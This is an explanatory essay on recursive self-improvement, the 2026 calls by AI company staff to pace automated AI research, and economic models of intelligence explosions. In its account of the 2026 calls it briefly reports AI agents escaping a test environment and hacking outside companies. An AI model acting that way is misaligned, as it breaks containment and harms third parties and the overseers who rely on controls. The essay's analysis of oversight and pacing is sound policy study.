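# Recursive self-improvement and the case for pacing automated AI research

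## What recursive self-improvement means and how the call for pacing arose

Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI systems to build better AI systems, which then do the same. The companies that make the most capable models now use those models for a growing share of this work. In 2026, more than a thousand of their employees and some of their leaders warned that this process could raise capabilities faster than people can understand or control the results. They favor pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance without stopping development.

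### How companies build a frontier model

A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. Developing one starts with ideas, such as a change to the network's design, a new source of data or a different way of training. Someone turns each idea into code and tries it on a small model first, because a full-sized attempt would use too much compute (the computing capacity that companies use to train models, run experiments and run finished models). Ideas that work are used in pretraining, a long run in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of documents. Researchers follow the run by its loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. Perplexity is another form of the same measure, and lower is better for both. Post-training then turns this predictor into a model that follows instructions and carries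 out tasks, partly by having it attempt many tasks and reinforcing whatever succeeds. During evaluation, staff test what the model can do and whether it behaves safely. If the model is good enough, it replaces its predecessor as the researchers' own tool. The time from one replacement to the next is the generation time.

AI systems can take over some of these steps more easily than others. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology in July 2025, arranges the work as a ladder, with software and hardware engineering at the bottom, then conducting experiments, then coming up with ideas, and strategy and leadership at the top. AI was first used at the bottom, for coding, and has also spread through post-training and evaluation, where models filter training data and grade answers that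 people would once have had to judge. One workshop participant from a frontier company had used internal AI tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for training future models. Agents can also debug a pretraining run and keep it from crashing, but pretraining still requires chips.

Choosing research goals is harder to automate than running experiments. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* that Claude could match or outperform skilled people at executing a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remained in its judgement about which goals to choose. People disagree about how much these gaps matter. Anthropic thinks most progress is incremental (scale something up, see what breaks, fix it, try again) and that Claude does this kind of work well. Some of the workshop's participants disagreed. They thought that AI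 first takes over the tasks that are unusually easy to describe and check, so quick progress on them only means reaching the next obstacle sooner. In the full sense, automated AI research covers the whole research process, including choosing ideas.

### Feedback, acceleration and autonomy

Much of the argument about recursive self-improvement is confused because people use the term for different things. A research note by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, compares the usages. Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, among others, apply the term to any feedback from what models can do to the improvement of models. Nathan Lambert reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, who wrote the June essay for Anthropic, reserve it for full autonomy, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor. Cunningham (2026),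 in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes that Clark's newsletter also allows a less strict, "prosaic" version, a compounding speedup in the productivity of the AI companies.

In the weakest sense, recursive self-improvement began long before language models, since most technologies contribute somewhere to their own improvement. Even in the strongest sense, where AI does all the research, it need not cause an explosion. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, and the difficulty grows faster than the research capacity that the improvements add, progress slows down. Acceleration could also begin while people still choose the research directions. For this reason, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, avoid the term in their models and study "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI systems are enough to speed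 up progress in AI capabilities without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute.

In such models, progress usually means higher algorithmic efficiency, which rises as better methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability. Whether growing research capacity outpaces the growing difficulty of research depends on the returns to research effort, *r*, which is roughly the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. Fully automated research accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. A software intelligence explosion is a self-sustaining acceleration that comes from better software alone, with hardware held fixed.

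A system that helps produce one better successor has made a gain, but *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) counts such gains as recursive self-improvement only if they continue along a sequence of systems, each helping to produce the next. This loop does not require a program that rewrites its own code. It can run through a research organisation made up of people, AI agents, automated tests and data centres, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out. The same paper warns that a rising share of AI participation does not by itself demonstrate a sustained loop, a caution that applies when a company announces what fraction of its code AI now writes. The broad sense of the term is still the most useful for describing current developments, provided one also states how strong the feedback is. "Full" recursive self-improvement can then refer to the case that needs no human work.

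### From Good's machine to the pause letter

The idea of recursive self-improvement dates to 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

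"Unquestionably" is too strong. Even if a machine can design a better one, the improvement may be small, and the next may be smaller. The philosopher David Chalmers stated the missing assumption in 2010 as a "proportionality thesis", on which increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Someone who expects ideas to become harder to find will reject it. Cunningham and colleagues credit the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky with popularising the phrase "recursive self-improvement", and plausibly with coining it. He had been writing since *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) about a "seed AI", which he later defined as an AI designed to understand, modify and recursively improve itself. By 2013 Yudkowsky was treating the size of the returns as an open problem, and it remains one, although companies now have data on it that nobody had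 then.

An earlier public call to slow down came in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter that eventually gathered more than 31,000 signatures. It called on all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. The signatories worried about a race to ever-larger models that nobody could understand or reliably control, but they did not mention AI systems doing AI research.

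Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks the proposal made little sense at the time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he asks, "What would you do with the extra time?" and compares studying the risks of those early models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The question is a little unfair to the signatories, who wanted laboratories and independent experts to use the six months to write shared safety protocols. Amodei's better point is that the models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone very effectively, so there was less misbehaviour to learn from.

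### The calls of 2026

Anthropic published its essay on 4 June 2026. Part of its evidence was the growth in models' time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The time horizon had risen from about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later. Favaro and Clark described three possible futures: the trend stalls, AI takes over most of the work while people still set directions, or AI systems build their own successors. They thought the evidence pointed to the second and did not rule out the third. They wrote that it would be good for the world to have "the option to slow or ..." frontier development, and Anthropic expected to slow down itself if the other leading developers verifiably did so too. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI had taken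 a different position the day before, saying that no one laboratory or company should decide the pace and that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules.

Some readers, including the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, doubted that Anthropic's essay was a genuine call to slow down (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*). The essay came out only days after the company had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. A mixed motive does not change how strong the feedback loop is, but it is a good reason to want outsiders to check the company's internal figures.

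On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into outside companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said afterwards that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 28 July, employees of the frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatories on the first day, according to Stan's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026), and 1,324 by 2 August, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2026). The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta AI.

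The signatories asked the US government to support international work on the technical means and rules needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the means of slowing down together do not exist. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by the blogger Zvi (2026), relays a rough count that put the signatories on the first evening at 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff. That is a lot of people for a letter of this kind, but the views of those who did not sign are unknown. The signatories' own views also differ. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote of a "possible need" for coordination, while Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race" that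 people must slow down to survive.

Amodei went further on 12 September, giving two reasons in his essay. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI, and that if unchecked, this progress could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. The second was the Hugging Face incident, which he took as a warning about what more capable agents with the same faults might do. He proposed three steps. The first was embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access to a company similar to an employee's, and Anthropic committed to this immediately. The second was common safety standards and limits on speed among companies in democratic countries, and the third was coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for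 a slowdown in new developments* that leaders of other large AI companies had joined the call by the following Monday. At the end of November, Amodei added an outline for legislation, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), and a 14-day waiting period before Anthropic may use a new frontier model to improve later ones.

### The argument in five premises

The case for pacing that emerges from these documents runs roughly as follows:

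1. AI systems are taking over the work of AI research.
2. As they do, AI progress may accelerate, and the acceleration may feed on itself.
3. People's ability to understand, test and control the resulting systems will not grow as fast.
4. Companies and governments are able to slow the process down.
5. They can use the time they gain to lower the risk.

Therefore they should limit the speed of the process. The employees' letter argues only for a weaker conclusion, that they should make sure they can limit it. This conclusion does not require premise 4 to be true now. The signatories think that premise is currently false and want someone to make it true.

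The evidence for premise 1 comes from experiments that give agents research tasks and from company records, though the companies choose which records to publish. Hardly anyone rejects the premise entirely.

Premise 2 does not follow from it. The workshop that Toner and colleagues describe produced several pictures of what automation might do: gains could compound until people are no longer involved; AI could do more and more of the work while capabilities still level off; the tasks AI cannot do could limit the speed of everything else; or researchers could keep finding new kinds of work that only they can do. Mathematical models show what each outcome would require, historical data on the returns to research help to choose among them, and surveys and forecasts record what informed people expect. These methods may not settle the matter in advance, because both optimists and sceptics about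 acceleration can explain away much contrary evidence. In a rough calibration dated three days after Amodei's essay, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the feedback is rising but still too weak for self-sustaining acceleration. This need not contradict Amodei, because AI can make research much faster than it was a year ago without the speedup being strong enough to keep itself going.

Incidents and safety tests provide evidence about premise 3. The premise could be true even if premise 2 were false, since a research process with fewer people is harder to oversee at any speed. It could also be false even if progress is fast, provided AI speeds up checking as much as building. Anthropic already has Claude review proposed changes to its code. The evidence on premise 4 comes from simulations of particular speed limits and the record of verifying other international agreements, and Anthropic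 concedes that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. Premise 5 depends on how quickly safety research produces results. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but there has been no slowdown long enough to test this.

Responses to these premises fall into roughly four camps. Amodei wants to pace development, keeping it slow enough for safety work to keep up. Proposed measures include waiting periods, a cap on the compute a company may spend on AI research and development, and a requirement for a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The second camp wants to pause or stop. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an international slowdown lasting many years.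 The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares pacing to driving a little slower through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. These two camps overlap, since the first option in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* is a temporary pause. The third camp would prepare but not slow down yet, which fits the broad consensus at the Georgetown workshop that explosive scenarios are possible and warrant preparation now. The fourth opposes any slowdown, arguing that it would delay the benefits of AI and hand the lead to less careful rivals. Amodei used to be close to this view. In an earlier essay, he called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable" because authoritarian countries would keep going.

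## Mathematical models of AI that speeds up AI research

Most models of a software intelligence explosion start from an equation that economists already had decades before AI systems did any research. It describes the balance between growing research capacity and the growing difficulty of research.

### The standard equation

The economist Charles Jones introduced the equation in 1995 to explain technological progress in whole economies. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, apply it to AI software in this form:

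dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here *A* is software quality (for example, algorithmic efficiency), and dA/dt is how fast it rises. *E* is research labour, measured in effective researchers. The exponents λ and β are constants that must be estimated from data.

λ describes what happens when more people work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. In practice some of them will try the same thing or wait for each other's results, so economists usually put λ below 1. At λ = 0.5, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.4 times as fast.

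β describes how much harder ideas become to find. Researchers can find each idea only once, and they tend to find the easy ones early. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives two examples of gains that AI research has already used up: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between the size of a model and the amount of data it learns from. To see what β does, divide both sides of the equation by *A*. The growth rate of software quality is then E^λ / A^β. With a fixed number of researchers, this falls as *A* rises. To keep it steady, E^λ has to rise as fast as A^β, which means that each doubling of research effort pays for λ/β doublings of software quality. This ratio is *r*, the returns to research effort.

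Now suppose that AI systems do all the research. If better software reduces the compute needed to run a model, then doubling efficiency lets a company run twice as many automated researchers on the same chips, so *E* is proportional to *A*. If better software instead gets a more capable model out of the same training compute, the company has better researchers, not more of them. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers then rises in proportion to the gain, an assumption they call "potentially questionable". Either way, E = kA for some constant k, and the equation becomes

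dA/dt = c × A^(1+λ−β)

where c is another constant. The growth rate is c × A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, it rises as the software improves, and progress accelerates. If λ is smaller, progress slows down. Since λ is larger than β exactly when λ/β is above 1, the threshold is r = 1.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) uses *r* for the exponent 1 + λ − β rather than the ratio λ/β. Both quantities exceed 1 when λ is greater than β, but their values otherwise differ. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.3, the ratio is 2 and Ord's exponent is 1.3.

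The weakest step is the assumption that *E* is proportional to *A*. It implies that enough copies of a mediocre researcher can replace an excellent one. Tadepalli points out that, on this view, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. If no number would be enough, running more copies of the same model helps less than the equation implies, and making the model more intelligent may help more.

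### Ten times faster in 17 months

Chan and colleagues work through an example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which are averages of historical estimates for three subfields of AI research. They take the first doubling of software quality to last 4.5 months, roughly the time in which better software now doubles training efficiency. Since λ − β = 0.39, each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes about 76% as long. A tenfold increase in the growth rate requires about 8.5 doublings. Rounding up to nine, the total time is

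4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

At that point, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. The doublings run as follows:

| Doubling | Length in months | Months since full automation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 3.4 | 7.9 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 12.5 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 14.0 |
| 6 | 1.1 | 15.1 |
| 7 | 0.9 | 16.0 |
| 8 | 0.7 | 16.7 |
| 9 | 0.5 | 17.2 |

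The example is cautious in starting at today's pace, because full automation would presumably bring a sudden increase in research labour. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10^13 tokens (short pieces of text) a day, and that a model uses about 500,000 tokens to do a day of a human researcher's work. That is equivalent to 20 million researchers, with a factor of ten of uncertainty in either direction, whereas the frontier companies employ thousands. The estimate assumes that expert-level models cost no more to run than today's models.

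The λ value of 1.40 is odd, though. Taken literally, it means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, so researchers help each other more than they get in each other's way. Jones's model does not allow λ to exceed 1. If λ is set to 1 and the ratio *r* is kept the same, β is about 0.72, each doubling takes about 82% as long as the one before, and the tenfold speedup takes about 23 months. So even an exact value of *r* would show only whether progress accelerates, not how quickly.

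A more serious problem is that in the equation every improvement speeds up research immediately, even if it requires training a new model. The training run for a frontier model can take three months or more. In the table, software quality doubles in less time than that from the third doubling onward, and the ninth doubling takes about two weeks. Doublings this fast are possible, because one new model can embody several doublings' worth of better methods, and some improvements, such as a way to run an existing model with less compute, need no training run. But if an improvement has to wait for a new model, the old models do the research until training finishes, and the gain does not compound during that time.

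If the workforce in the example improved only once every three months, when a new model is ready, and everything else stayed the same, the nine doublings would take about 27 months instead of 17, which is still very fast.

### Generation time

Under the standard equation, extending the table forever gives infinitely many doublings that together take only about 19 months. Software quality therefore goes to infinity at a definite date, and its graph has a vertical asymptote there, which mathematicians call a singularity. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally. The usual view is that progress could follow such a curve for a long way before something stops it.

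Ord shows that the asymptote depends on treating the feedback as continuous. In reality, AI systems improve in steps. Let A_n be a system's capability after *n* trips round the feedback loop, and let each trip add an amount f(A_n) that depends on the capability reached so far:

A_(n+1) = A_n + f(A_n)

In the stepwise version, capability is finite after any given number of steps, however fast *f* grows, because there have been finitely many gains, each of them finite. If f(A) = A², the continuous version reaches infinity at a fixed date. The stepwise version roughly doubles the number of digits in *A* at each step, which is much faster than exponential growth but never reaches infinity.

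To reach an asymptote, the system would have to get through infinitely many steps in a finite time, so the generation times would have to shrink fast enough that their sum is finite. Ord calls this the Zeno condition. Generations of six months, three months, six weeks and so on, each half as long as the last, add up to one year. Generations of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on also shrink towards zero, but too slowly, and their sum grows without limit. Capability must also grow without bound over the infinite series of steps. Ord proves that there is an asymptote if and only if both conditions hold.

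Neither condition can make up for a failure of the other. In Ord's first example, a loop multiplies capability by 2^A every time, an enormous gain, but has no asymptote because its generation time shrinks only as 1/n. In another, the *n*th trip adds only 1/n to capability, but the loop has an asymptote because its generation time shrinks slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a more natural case in 1985. If automated researchers double the speed of computers in two years, they then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and the series ends in a singularity after four years.

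Generation time is easy to confuse with doubling time. If each generation brings more doublings than the last, the doubling time can shrink towards zero while the generation time stays at three months. An observer might mistake the shrinking doubling time for a sign of a coming singularity.

Generation times depend on what is being improved. An agent can rewrite its own scaffold (the software around a model that lets it use tools and plan) in seconds, but Ord thinks such loops would soon run out of improvements if the model itself stayed the same. Improving pretraining takes months, and developing a new way of making chips can take decades. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), an earlier statement of the case for an explosion, considers AI systems that shorten the loop itself by making the training of their successors faster. But Ord notes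 that nobody suggests this could continue indefinitely. Generation times have some minimum above zero, and a legally required waiting period would raise it.

Even with a floor on generation time, growth can be faster than exponential if the gain per generation rises more than in proportion to capability. Growth that is faster than exponential but has no asymptote is the default in stepwise models, but it requires a very particular equation in continuous ones. Ord finds a slightly less extreme course plausible, in which each generation multiplies capability by a constant factor. Under this course, progress is at first exponential at human speed. It then accelerates as AI shortens the generation time, becomes a much steeper exponential once generations are as short as they can get, and levels off as the systems approach some limit of their hardware, algorithms or training data.

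*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. Its central quantity compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder. When this quantity is below 1, the effects of each improvement weaken from cycle to cycle. When research moves very fast, the length of the development cycle becomes the limiting factor, and rising difficulty can later end the acceleration.

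Progress could still be fast. Ord points out that if AI only made research ten times faster, with no further acceleration, each year would bring as much progress as humans alone would make in a decade. For someone deciding whether to pace AI development, that possibility matters more than the asymptote.

### Compute, data and slow processes

Chan and colleagues describe four frictions that could hold the loop back: diminishing returns, limits on compute and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and processes that take time. The equation already includes diminishing returns, through λ and β. Training runs are the most important of the slow processes, and companies can partly get around them by improving the same model repeatedly through post-training or by making training more efficient. How much these workarounds help is unclear.

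Compute could be the harder limit. Researchers need it to test their ideas, and they do not know how large a test has to be. Suppose an experiment is informative only if it is some fixed fraction of the size of a frontier training run. As frontier runs grow, experiments have to grow with them. Better algorithms do not help, because they make the experiment and the frontier run more efficient in the same proportion. The limited data suggest that a software intelligence explosion is impossible in this case. But researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models to large ones, and automated researchers might learn to do it better. Chan and colleagues leave the question open, and I see no way for theory to close it. <br>

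Data limit progress more in some fields than in others. The supply of internet text is on course to grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress beyond 2028. In mathematics and coding, companies have reduced their dependence on it by having models generate attempts and learn from the successful ones. AI research suits this method because an agent can change a training program and see whether the model trains faster. In biology, feedback comes from laboratories and is slow and expensive. So AI could improve at an accelerating rate in AI research but not in most other fields. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this in their models by separating "narrow" capabilities, such as finding algorithmic improvements, from "broad" ones with wide economic value.

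### Tasks that only people can do

E = kA describes a world in which people do none of the research. Before that, people may still do some of the research for a long time, and their part could slow down the rest. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, calls such tasks weak links. Computers invert matrices very quickly, for example, but people still decide which matrix to invert. On this view, economic growth accelerates only after the vast majority of the weak links are gone.

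Tadepalli's model shows how strong this objection is. AI systems can do some share of research tasks, and people do the rest. Because the tasks complement each other, a surplus of one kind of work only partly makes up for a shortage of another. Even with unlimited AI labour, research capacity cannot exceed a ceiling of

(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

times what the human researchers could achieve alone, where α is the share of tasks that AI can do and σ measures how easily one task substitutes for another. With σ = 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses, the ceiling is about 6 when AI can do half the tasks and about 370 when it can do 90% of them. The ceiling rises so steeply because people can concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks.

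An explosion in this model requires AI systems to become both more capable, so that they can take over more tasks, and more efficient, so that the same compute does more work. Research still runs into the ceiling if only efficiency improves, and if only capability improves, a fixed amount of compute has to cover more and more tasks. The slower of the two improvements limits the pace of research, and Tadepalli's calibration suggests that efficiency is more likely to be the constraint. An explosion can happen even though AI never takes over all the tasks in this model, as long as the human share keeps shrinking fast enough.

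The objection that people will always do something therefore holds only if there is a core of tasks whose share stops shrinking, because the ceiling then stops rising. Whether AI research has such a core is an empirical question, and choosing research goals is the obvious candidate. Tadepalli's model also counts only the compute that runs automated researchers, so it doesn't show whether experiments could run short of compute.

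### Feedback through chips and the economy

The models so far treat AI software as a closed system. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) connects it to the rest of the economy. Better software helps engineers design better chips, and better chips make software research more productive. Higher economic output also pays for more research and more compute. Growth becomes explosive if these loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

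Cunningham and colleagues use elasticities to add up such loops. An elasticity is the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1% change in another. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it, and progress accelerates if the strengths of all the loops add up to more than 1. In the standard equation, existing software affects the speed of progress directly with elasticity 1 − β and, under full automation, through research labour with elasticity λ. The total is 1 + λ − β, so the condition is again that λ exceeds β. Loops through chips or investment add to this total, so software research with an *r* below 1, which would slow down on its own, might accelerate as part of a larger system. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* makes the same point about companies that share improvements: the whole field can become self-amplifying even when no single company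 is.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues report in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a plain-language account of their model, that automating 13% of tasks in every sector would be enough for explosive growth. In the model, automating a task in hardware research contributes about ten times as much as automating one in the production of final goods. In a simulation with software research fully automated and 5% of tasks automated elsewhere, a singularity occurs within six years.

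These numbers depend on how Davidson and colleagues combine tasks in their model, which lets additional AI labour keep raising output however scarce human labour is. If human tasks are a bottleneck, each addition of AI labour raises output by less, and the resulting growth trails off. They accept this, but reply that growth can still be explosive if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. They also warn that an economy only just above the threshold could take many decades to show anything dramatic. They call their result "a statement about possibility", and the 13% is best read that way.

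### How many researchers can work at once

In the standard equation, doubling the workforce speeds up progress by the same factor whether it goes from one thousand to two thousand or from ten million to twenty million. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) finds this implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to identify improvements, install them and test them, usually several times over.

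Trammell therefore adds "parallelization technology", which is whatever lets people or agents divide up work, coordinate it and combine the results. Anthropic's tools for running teams of agents are an example. Effective research effort is limited by whichever is scarcer, the available labour or the technology for using it in parallel. If this technology improves at least as fast as the labour grows, the standard result still holds. If it improves more slowly than labour grows but faster than the technological frontier, there is still an explosion, but a slower one. If it improves only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely.

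The problem applies to AI research for two reasons. First, some computations in training runs and experiments must wait for earlier ones to finish, and adding chips does not shorten the wait. Second, a million researchers are useful only if they can find a million things worth doing and learn from each other's results.

Trammell himself gives the best reply, which is that AI agents should be much easier to coordinate than people because they can start with identical knowledge and share code and experiment logs without years of training. Developers might also make agents more intelligent, or more varied in how they think, instead of only adding more of them. Trammell expects automation to bring a large one-time jump in the number of researchers who can work together, and he still thinks a technological explosion is probable. He worries that in the long run the number of agents could keep growing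 faster than anyone's ability to use them.

I find the objection more pressing than this suggests. <br>

### Lossy self-improvement

Limits on parallel work could constrain research early, because full automation would increase the research workforce from thousands to millions almost at once, far outside the range in which anyone has measured λ. Trammell proposes testing this directly by giving increasingly large groups of agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, for a fixed time and finding the group size at which extra agents mostly duplicate each other's work.

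AI researcher Nathan Lambert thinks the limits are already visible. In his 2026 Interconnects essay *Lossy self-improvement*, he accepts that models are becoming central to AI development but expects friction to keep progress closer to linear than exponential. He writes that a researcher gains a lot from running three or four agents, and that some people can make use of 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 useful tasks a day. He cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design under which the part of a job that cannot be split up limits the speedup from adding workers. If 90% of a job can be split up, adding workers can make it at most ten times faster.

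Lambert also argues that agents are good at improving a single number, such as pretraining loss, while the best researchers make many ideas work together in a model that people find useful. He recalls great excitement between 2017 and 2022 about software that would design neural networks automatically, but says it never changed his job. The last source of friction he names is that people will keep deciding who gets billions of dollars of compute, though he does not think this slows progress much.

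The best reply to Lambert is that most of these frictions limit the size of the speedup without making progress linear. If Amdahl's law limited the speedup to tenfold, research that was advancing exponentially would still advance exponentially, at ten times the rate, which is Ord's decade of progress each year. AI systems may also take over thinking up tasks, although Lambert expects them to run into the same problem. His argument for linear progress requires the difficulty of research to keep growing about as fast as the help that AI provides, and he supports this with experience and examples but no estimate. Amodei's report of drastically faster progress since the summer doesn't refute Lambert, who expected 2026 to feel like a huge step and warned that the bottom of every S-curve feels like an exponential.

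### What a model can and cannot show

Models are good at showing which conclusions do not follow. For example, an *r* above 1 does not guarantee an explosion, because experiments may run short of compute or agents may interfere with one another, and an explosion is still possible when *r* is below 1, because chips and investment may supply the missing feedback. But the parameter values have to come from outside the models, and even good measurements of them would leave much uncertain.

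One reason is that the parameters may change. Whether growth has an asymptote depends on the returns at every level of capability, including levels nobody has reached, so Ord concludes that measurements over a limited range can neither confirm an explosion nor rule one out. Such measurements are still evidence. Cunningham and colleagues also note that current acceleration may not continue, and Chan and colleagues say that *r* must eventually fall below 1 because computation has physical limits.

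The equation itself may also fail. Economists have tested it against growth of a few percent a year, but growth in an intelligence explosion would be much faster. The equation also implies that infinite labour would produce infinite progress in finite time, which cannot be right if some problems have to be solved in sequence.

Whether progress counts as faster than exponential can also depend on the scale used to measure *A*. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which have improved roughly linearly on the usual rating scale, Elo. But Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, and on that measure the same programs have improved exponentially. Measures of general AI capability have the same problem. A model's time horizon could even go to infinity without the model becoming infinitely intelligent, since this would mean only that it had become perfectly reliable at the kinds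 of task in the test.

Better data would help with some of this. Ord suggests requiring frontier companies to report their generation times for pretraining and post-training. Chan and colleagues want to know how companies divide their research spending among people, compute for experiments and compute for running automated researchers, because outsiders cannot estimate *r* properly without those figures.

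## What historical data say about whether the feedback loop accelerates

Researchers can estimate the returns to research effort, *r*, from how fast AI software improved in the past and how fast the research effort behind it grew. For a period of steady progress, *r* is the number of times efficiency doubled divided by the number of times effort doubled. If efficiency doubled three times while effort doubled twice, *r* was 1.5.

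Both numbers are hard to estimate. Outsiders know little about the compute used to develop models released since 2024, and economists disagree about whether to measure research effort in people, papers, chips or some mixture. Many of the estimates are close to 1, so seemingly minor choices about measurement can change whether an estimate implies that the loop accelerates.

### Rates of algorithmic progress

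Much of this work relies on a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and others for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. They compared 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months (95% interval: 4.5 to 14.3 months), about a threefold gain each year. They inferred this progress indirectly, by crediting better algorithms with whatever improvement the growth in compute did not explain.

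Cunningham and colleagues and Tadepalli collect several other estimates, which come to the following yearly gains:

| What became more efficient | Gain per year |
|---|---|
| Pretraining language models, 2012–2023 | 3-fold |
| Training a model to the level of GPT-2, 2019–2026 | 2.5-fold |
| Training image classifiers | 2.5-fold |
| Running open-weight models at a fixed score on science questions | 3.2-fold |
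| All stages of language model development (2025 estimate) | 3.5-fold |
| All stages of language model development (2026 estimate) | 10-fold |

Most of these rates are similar, but the last is higher. A tenfold gain equals about 2.1 successive threefold gains, so if the last estimate is right, *r* is about twice what the threefold figure implies for the same growth in research effort.

### Returns in three fields of AI research

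*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimated *r* for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and language models. It measured research effort by the number of papers that the database OpenAlex lists in each field. (Chan and colleagues describe the measure as unique authors, but the paper's own appendix describes counts of papers.) The central estimates run from about 1.2 to 1.9. The estimate for language models is 1.89, with a 90% interval from 1.07 to 3.21. The interval for computer vision runs from 0.73 to 2.09, and the one for reinforcement learning from 0.38 to 2.71, so the data for those two fields are compatible with a loop that accelerates and with one that slows down.

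The odd λ of 1.40 in the 17-month example also comes from these estimates. Ho and Whitfill call values above 1 unrealistic and explain that the data are too thin to estimate the exponents separately. For each field they had only an average rate of software progress, not a year-by-year record, and two steady trends determine only the ratio of λ to β. A λ of 0.7 with a β of about 0.5 would fit the data as well as 1.40 with 1.01.

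The 17-month figure therefore has little support from the data, even if *r* is right. If λ is 0.5 and the ratio stays the same, the tenfold speedup takes about 44 months.

A problem with the ratio itself may also explain the oddness. Researchers had far more compute at the end of the period than at the beginning, so each paper may have come to represent more research. In that case, true effort grew faster than the number of papers, and the estimates of λ and *r* are too high by the same factor. If β stays at 1.01 and λ is reduced to 1, the highest value that Jones's model allows, *r* is 0.99.

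Other errors could push the estimate up or down. A count of language papers leaves out ideas from other fields, such as the "residual connections" in today's language models, which owe much to computer vision. Ho and Whitfill suspect that broader measures of research effort would show slower growth, because academic research has grown more slowly than the AI companies. Slower growth in effort would mean a higher *r*. They found no good way to correct for this, since many computer vision papers contributed nothing to language models.

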